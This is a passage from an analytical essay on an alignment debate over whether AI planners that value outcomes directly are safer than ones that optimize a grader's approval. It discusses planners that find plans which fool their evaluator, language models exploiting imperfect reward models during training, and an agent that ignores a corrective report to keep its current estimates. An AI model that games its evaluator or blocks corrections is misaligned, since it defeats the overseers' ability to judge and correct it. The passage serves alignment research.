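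Turner replies that values, unlike graders, don't have to be exact. He imagines two people, one fanatical about pink diamonds and the other about white ones. If both became superintelligent, he expects that both would make diamonds, while an AI that cared about evaluations of diamonds would not. In his account, many defects in a value are harmless because the value directs the search and isn't what the search exploits. For example, a person might have a value that took over completely whenever she saw one particular QR code, and her life could still turn out much the same.

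Shah's concern is that a wrong value directs an agent's search as powerfully as a right one. He did not dispute that an agent can survive a missing or weakened piece of its values. Turner's example of pink and white diamonds doesn't address this concern, because both are diamonds. An agent that pursued quartz instead would have a wrong value, and Turner's essays don't show that training would reliably produce only harmless errors.

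Foster defended Turner by comparing what the two designs require. If designers want a planner that makes diamonds by seeking a grader's approval, they must get it to care about that grader's ratings and also find a grader it can't exploit. If they instead get the planner to care about diamonds themselves, that is all they have to do, and the planner will use its own intelligence to avoid mistakes about diamonds. Both designs require the planner to form the right concept, of a grader or of a diamond, but Foster thinks any difference in difficulty there is far smaller than the difficulty of finding an unexploitable grader.

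Shah argues that both requirements arise because people find it hard to evaluate an AI's plans accurately. If people evaluate plans inaccurately, they will reward the wrong ones in training and instil the wrong values. People who can evaluate plans accurately already have a grader that is hard to fool, so solving the problem for Foster's preferred design also solves it for the other one. Shah calls this argument loose and gives an exception. Instilling values might take only an 80% solution, while a planner that seeks a grader's approval might need one that is more than 99% complete.

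Much of the dispute could depend on that exception. Good average accuracy may be enough to instil a value, but a grader whose score a capable planner tries to maximize has to be accurate even in the worst case, which KataGo's network was not. However, Turner and Foster can't assume that average accuracy is enough, because an agent may start to exploit its trainer's mistakes during training, as the language models did when Gao and colleagues rewarded them with an imperfect reward model.

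Foster eventually agreed that it wasn't obvious which design was better, though he still favoured planners that pursue values directly. Shah, if he had to choose, leaned towards grader-optimizers for tasks where people don't yet know what they want. People can put off choosing between diamonds and sapphires if the planner follows their later judgement, but not if it already values diamonds.

Shah also asked where the difference would appear in a working program. Turner had sketched a planner that values diamonds. It starts with a plan, proposes a change, predicts the result, and keeps the change if its internal test for diamonds gives a higher score. Shah thought this looked like a grader-optimizer, since the loop's only apparent purpose is to raise the score. Turner first answered that a grader-optimizer would have a different test, one that responds to a grader's output instead of to diamonds.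 He later added that the part that proposes changes would also differ, because training would have tuned it to different things. Shah replied that Turner's case for safety then depends on the training history, which his comparison of the two designs had left out.

Shah seems to be right about this. The loop is a hill-climber like the one that set 1,000 switches to suit the evaluator. If each small step from diamonds towards imitations raises the score, and the proposer suggests those steps, the loop will end at imitations, whatever we say it is aiming at.

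### Wei Dai's question about wide searches

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, said of his own planning that the more plans he considers and the more widely he searches, the more likely he is to find an unusually good plan, but also one that misleads him into doing something very bad. He can improve how he evaluates plans so that he can safely search more widely. But he asked whether it still makes sense to say he isn't a grader-optimizer if he ends up considering a great many plans and taking the one he rates highest.

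Turner answers that it does, because the high rating is a side effect of how Wei Dai thinks and not his motive. As a test, he imagines that someone could hand Wei Dai the plan Wei Dai would rate highest of all possible plans. A grader-optimizer would want that plan above all else. Wei Dai might be curious to read it, but he would not ask for it in order to carry it out, because the top-rated plan probably exploits his judgement.

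The distinction is meaningful because the test separates two motives that could otherwise produce the same ordinary plans. But the difference in motive gives no protection once a plan that fools the evaluator is on the list. If two planners give the same scores to the same million proposals and take the top one, they get the same plan, even if one wants diamonds and the other wants ratings. The motive can matter earlier, by affecting which plans the planner proposes and how long it searches, or later, if the planner has reason to distrust a score.

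### Mistaken by whose standard

Someone who says an evaluator overrates a plan must have some other standard in mind. This is easy for the diamond company, which wanted diamonds and can compare the scores with that. When Wei Dai talked about improving his own evaluations, another commenter asked by what standard they would be better.

One suggestion was that a person's judgement approximates an idealized standard, such as what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Someone objected that people don't know what their idealized standard is. Most have never heard of the idea, yet they still catch themselves making bad judgements.

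Another suggestion is that a plan fools someone if it looks better to them beforehand than it does afterwards. A friend might convince a man that he would like coffee, but after one sip he finds it disgusting. An investor might discover that a strategy was far more likely to lose her client's money than she had thought. This standard doesn't require a theory of what people would ideally want, but it can only identify mistakes that a person is able to notice later.

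The standards give different verdicts on the diamond company's two overrated plans.

| Standard | The mine, which has less ore than predicted | The imitation stones |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers wanted | Mistake | Mistake |
| What the planner would conclude with more knowledge and thought | Mistake | Depends on whether it would still count them as diamonds |
| What its evaluator says afterwards | Mistake | No mistake |

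Byrnes thinks this explains why a planner that values things directly can seem free of internal conflict. If a programmer wants an AI to make diamonds, but its concept of a diamond differs from hers, she sees it exploiting a loophole, while by its own standard it has found an excellent way to make diamonds. The conflict still exists, but it is between her and the AI, so a description of the AI alone leaves it out.

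Some planners have no second standard by which to judge their evaluator's score. Shah's example is the idealized agent AIXI, whose rewards come from outside it. Unless another part of the agent can question the rewards, it makes no sense to say that AIXI thinks they are mistaken, and AIXI would not do better by its own standard if it stopped pursuing them. Foster, who had argued that grader-optimization works against an agent's own interests, conceded that this claim was too strong for agents of this kind.

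A planner that can question its evaluator may still have no ready answer. Shah imagines an AI that values diamonds and discovers that its factories would use less energy if it let in some impurities. With many factories, even a 0.001% saving is worthwhile. But the AI's concept of a diamond came from its training, which may never have settled how impure a diamond can be. The AI would have to decide what it meant by a diamond before it could tell whether its evaluator was overrating the impure stones.

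## Whether a planner can steer its search away from fooling plans

Turner accepts that a planner that values diamonds can overrate a plan by accident. He argues that it would learn which lines of thought tend to mislead it and avoid them, as a sensible person does. His sketch of the planner, which Shah questioned, is in pseudocode (a program outline written for people to read), so readers can check where the protection would come from.

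### Turner's planning loop

The planner starts with a plan to do nothing, predicts the outcome and scores the prediction. It then uses its world model to generate five changes to the plan. It considers them one at a time, predicting the outcome of each changed plan, and keeps the first change that raises the score. It repeats this with five more changes until none of the five raises the score, then carries out the plan.

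For the diamond company, doing nothing scores zero. The planner might first add "rent a press", which scores 50 carats, then "rent twenty-nine more", which brings the score to 1,500, then "swap ten presses for gas chambers", which brings it to 1,800. A plan can also be to think in a different way. Turner's notes on the code allow for a plan that runs another kind of search, for instance for better ways to make diamonds. He says the code leaves a lot out. (It also contains a slip. Where it should predict the consequences of the changed plan, it predicts those of the old one, so a literal copy would never accept a change.)

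This planner still has an evaluator, which Turner calls a diamond-shard. "Shard" is his word for a learned influence on decisions. In his pseudocode, the diamond-shard produces a score because the planner has to compare predictions. A search that keeps changes with a higher score can exploit errors in that score. Elsewhere, Turner says a value doesn't have to produce a number. His example is a person whose fondness for candy consists of a few thousand small rules, one of which makes her salivate if she hears the word "candy" when somewhat hungry. She would still like candy without that rule, and nothing in her head adds the rules up into a score that a search could maximize.

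### How much selection twenty rounds allow

Choosing among five changes makes any one of them at most five times as likely, by the same bound that applies to a list of finished plans. But each round starts from the plan that the last round produced, so the factors multiply. Suppose the planner changes its plan in each of twenty rounds. The chance that it makes one particular series of changes is at most

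5^20 ≈ 10^14

times the chance that the proposer would produce the same series if the planner accepted every first suggestion. The planner examines no more than 100 changes along the way. If it ranked 100 finished plans instead, it could favour any one of them by a factor of 100 at most.

A short list of candidates is weak evidence of safety. Turner says he considers at most three plans in most planning sessions and relies mostly on his habits of thought. But each of those plans may result from dozens of smaller choices, and the number of plans doesn't measure how strongly those choices favoured a high score.

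The figure of 10^14 is an upper bound, and Turner's loop would usually stay far below it, because it keeps the first improvement it finds and not the best of the five. If a fraction p of all proposals are improvements, the loop multiplies the chance of each one by

(1 − (1 − p)^5) / p.

The factor is about 1.9 when half of the proposals are improvements, and twenty such rounds multiply the chance of a series by about 560,000. The factor approaches five only when improvements are rare.

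Even a huge factor may not be enough to reach a strange plan. Suppose a fooling plan requires twenty particular changes, and each is the only improvement available at that step. This gives the loop the best chance of finding the plan.

| Chance that one proposal is the right change | All twenty without scoring | All twenty with the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in a million | 53% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10^20 | 1 in 57 million |
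| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10^40 | 1 in 10^26 |

The danger depends on how ordinary the steps toward a fooling plan are. A company that already buys equipment and handles gems could arrive at imitation stones through a series of unremarkable suggestions. The loop won't reach a plan that needs twenty bizarre thoughts in a row. It also won't reach a fooling plan if one of the needed changes lowers the score, such as giving up a working gas chamber before the imitation factory is ready.

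Shah argues that the planner would be more likely to find a fooling plan if designers replaced the proposer's sampled changes with a direct search for whatever maximizes the shard's output. He attributes this to the planner considering different plans, since its motive would stay the same.

### Scoring the act of considering a plan

One commenter on Turner's essays noticed that a planner that ranks all possible plans considers the consequences of carrying out each plan, but not of the method it uses to generate them. If it also considered the method, it would predict that ranking every plan ends with a fooling plan, and it would drop the method.

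Turner calls agents that can think about their own thinking *reflective*. A blogger is reflective when she wonders whether another five minutes of thought would improve her post. Turner suggests that her world model predicts her own future mental states along with everything else. If so, her values can guide what she thinks about next, just as they guide her other decisions.

Suppose a dealer offers the diamond company a 900-page prospectus for a mine. The planner knows that the prospectus convinced all twenty earlier buyers and that their mines yielded 100 carats on average. If the planner read the prospectus and considered the purchase in detail, it would score buying the mine at 50,000 carats. Before reading, however, it scores the plan to read and consider the prospectus at about 100, because it expects to be convinced and to get a mine like the other buyers' mines. The gas chamber scores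 2,200, so the planner doesn't read the prospectus.

In Turner's own, more exotic example, the planner could consider in detail how to build a highly persuasive superintelligence, which then persuades the planner to build it. For illustration, he gives the act of evaluating this plan a score of −1 and the plan itself the largest whole number a program can store. The scores are consistent because the planner gives the low one before evaluating the plan and would give the high one only after the plan had misled it.

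He also describes a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If the man knows this about himself and starts out somewhere else, he will stay away from the house and try to get rid of the tendency. To do this, he needs good judgement only while he is outside the house.

Vivek Hebbar, another participant in the discussion, applied the idea to the choice of search method. He imagines an evaluator that tries to approximate some ideal standard and has to score the plan "search widely and take whatever this evaluator rates highest". The evaluator can predict that some plans would fool it, so it gives the wide search a low score. It would also favor being replaced by an evaluator it expected to be more accurate. Turner doubts that people have an ideal standard beyond their ordinary values, but he thinks ordinary values can lead to the same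 caution.

### What the planner has to know beforehand

To avoid the prospectus, the planner had to recognize it without reading it. That requires a description that is safe to think about but still identifies the dangerous plans, such as "written by someone who gains if I believe it". An unusually high score can't be that description, because the planner sees the score only after evaluating the plan. It can still distrust the plan then, unless whatever raised the score also damaged its judgement.

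A fooling plan is harder to recognize when the search moves in small steps. The planner might refuse to read 900 pages but agree to look at the summary, then one map, then the chapter that explains the map. If each step looks harmless by itself, the planner needs to predict where the steps lead.

The planner also has to be right about its own thinking. If it believed that it could see through any sales talk, it would predict that reading the prospectus would take an afternoon and might reveal a bargain, so it would choose to read it. The twenty earlier buyers may well have reasoned this way.

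### Whether a grader could have the same foresight

Shah thinks designers could give a grader all of these protections. Turner had imagined a grader that is given only the finished plan, such as an instruction to synthesize a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond. Shah agrees that an actor could easily get a bad plan past such a grader. He thinks a good grader would also be given the reasoning that produced the plan, and would reject any plan to search for errors in the grader or to make the actor much more capable without improving the grader to match.

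Wei Dai made a similar suggestion about Turner's imaginary group of thinkers who spend 5,000 years grading a plan. If he were the grader, he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving himself and his AI helpers. If he still weren't sure he could judge the plan safely, he would return an error code without looking at it. Turner replied that unless the whole procedure is perfectly robust, some plan will get past it.

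Foster said that if an actor wants only high ratings, the grader must rate some plan for strengthening the grader above every plan that tricks it. Otherwise the actor has a reason to trick the grader instead of strengthening it. Shah agreed, but didn't see how this bore on their disagreement.

A planner's design seems to affect whether it can steer away from fooling plans, because the two designs use the same foresight in opposite ways. A planner that values diamonds loses interest in the prospectus when it predicts that the prospectus would mislead it, whereas an actor that wants approval becomes more interested when it predicts that the prospectus would mislead its grader. Shah is right that a grader need not be naive, but whenever a trick would score higher than an honest plan, the actor in his design uses its intelligence to get the trick past the grader.

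Shah is also less confident than Turner that a planner that values diamonds would protect itself as it became more capable. He compares it to giving people the ability to edit their own brains, and expects that several of them would destroy themselves through carelessness. Turner anticipated a similar worry in an imagined exchange with Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, in which Soares objects that getting smarter looks a lot like considering more options, which brings back the optimizer's curse. Turner answers that a planner that cares about diamonds won't want to become so "smart" that it deludes itself, and will reject the upgrade if it can predict that result. That prediction would be hard to make, because the planner would have to foresee how it would think with abilities it has never had.

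### Whether avoidance generalizes better than the evaluator

The planning-module answer expresses doubt that a rule against fooling plans would hold up any better than the evaluator, as with the "patches" in the Liemonds exchange. It compares the plans to needles in a haystack. A good searcher will soon find one of a thousand needles, and if the rule removes all but five, the searcher is still looking for those five. In Turner's loop, for example, a rule that blocks 99% of the routes to a fooling plan might cut the chance of reaching one to a hundredth, but three more rounds of selection could in the worst case make up for that by raising the chance 125-fold (5^3).

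However, a rule for avoiding plans that fool the evaluator can be much simpler than the evaluator itself. Someone who can't find the flaw in a design for a perpetual motion machine can still know that it has one. The company's planner might not detect a false ore report on page 612 of the prospectus, but it has information about what happened to the earlier buyers. A rule based on that information works because it uses evidence that isn't in the prospectus. A rule learned from the same examples as the evaluator may have the same blind spots, as the five predictors on the Wall task probably did.

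Another commenter on Turner's essays imagines value-child in a new environment, where he has to study by himself on a tropical island with a grandmother who bakes him cakes and never disciplines him. His old habits don't cover cakes or the sound of the ocean. He could still ask whether each new temptation would distract him, and make a rule against it if so. To do that, the commenter argues, he must have "working hard" as an explicit goal, in addition to the habits that used to make him work.

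The commenter then worries that a planner with an explicit goal can maximize it, and that the goal may leave out something the old habits protected. For example, a kind person with separate habits of not killing, cheering people up and being a good friend might combine them into a single theory of the good, and then do something terrible for its sake. Turner's case for safety relies partly on values that no search can maximize, but a planner may need to make those values more explicit before it can foresee its mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

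### Errors that only the designers see

Better foresight doesn't resolve Byrnes's objection that a planner judges its plans by its own standard, not its designers'. Reflective avoidance protects the diamond company against the prospectus because the planner can foresee a nearly empty vault, which its evaluator correctly scores low. It doesn't protect the company against the imitation stones, because the planner foresees the result of looking into them just as accurately, but its evaluator scores that result highly.

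Turner rejects the claim that such a planner searches for differences between its values and those of its designers. If his child likes mocha and he likes latte, he says, the child isn't looking for drinks that the child would overrate and Turner would dislike. This describes the child's motives fairly, but the difference in taste is harmless because each of them can order his own coffee, whereas the diamond company has only one budget to spend on either set of values. Turner grants that an AI that valued paperclips would make plans that are systematically bad for people. He attributes this to a conflict over power and resources, not to the optimizer's curse, but the company would lose its diamonds whichever explanation is right.

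### The record of people and of AI systems

Turner cites people as evidence that reflective avoidance can work, since they are effective reflective agents. Wei Dai thinks people are also evidence of its limits, because they often get scammed, join cults or adopt crazy ideologies even though they can reflect on their own thinking. Turner replied that in most of these cases, someone else was working to persuade the victims. Wei Dai answered that many such religions and philosophies came from people who were sincerely trying to answer hard questions for themselves.

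He then asked whether an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does, and might come across dangerous ideas just as often. Turner said the religious examples had made him think dangerous thoughts were more common than he had assumed, but he didn't think this changed his case against ranking every possible plan or aiming at a score.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested the central claim on reasoning models, language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. A direct test would have to show that a model avoids a line of thought because it foresees that the thought would distort its evaluation. Researchers could give a model a folder of proposals, one of which reliably persuades models that read it to make a bad choice. They could then compare how often the model opens that proposal with and without a record of what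 earlier readers chose. A model that read the proposal and rejected it would show good judgement, but not avoidance.

### What hindsight can correct

A planner that fails to foresee a mistake may still learn from it. A comment on Byrnes's post *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) makes this point about agents that never stop learning. Whenever such an agent does something unfamiliar, the result becomes part of its experience, so it can't spend most of its time in situations it knows nothing about. The comment allows for two exceptions, irreversible actions and situations the agent deliberately never explores.

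The error about the mine with too little ore is easy to correct. The company buys the mine, gets 600 carats instead of the predicted 1,400, and learns to expect less from similar mines. Ranking plans speeds up this learning, because the planner carries out the plans it overrates and sees their actual yields. It doesn't learn about the plans it underrates, because it never tries them. If the planner wrongly predicted only 500 carats from the gas chamber, it would rent presses every year, get the 1,900 carats it expected, and never discover that the chamber would have yielded 2,100.

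Avoidance makes this second problem worse. A planner that never opens a prospectus won't find out that some dealers are honest, so a mistaken rule for avoiding plans may never be corrected. Small trials are a compromise. For example, the company can drill a few test holes before it buys a mine. But trials work only if the fault shows up on a small scale, which it wouldn't if the mine had rich ore near the surface and none below.

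To learn from hindsight, the planner must also survive its mistakes. If each overrated plan has a 5% chance of bankrupting the company, the company has about a 36% chance of surviving twenty of them. Some mistakes also leave the planner unable to recognize them. If it changes its evaluator for the worse, it will judge the results with the changed evaluator and may see nothing wrong.

The company could make imitation stones for years without noticing a mistake. At the end of each year, the evaluator counts 40,000 carats, as predicted. A planner that learns from its scores then becomes more likely to repeat the plan. In many learning agents, a separate reward signal corrects the evaluator's estimates after each action. That helps only if the reward distinguishes diamonds from imitations, for example because it depends on a jeweller's report.

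Reinforcement learning researchers have built an agent that chooses which experiences to learn from. For each new experience, it predicts how it would behave with and without learning from it. It scores both behaviours with its current estimates and learns only if doing so doesn't lower the score. This can stop a misleading experience from changing what the agent pursues, but it could also block a correction. If the agent's current estimates favour imitation stones, learning from a jeweller's report that they are worthless would lead it to make fewer of them. The agent would score that change as a loss, so it would ignore the report.
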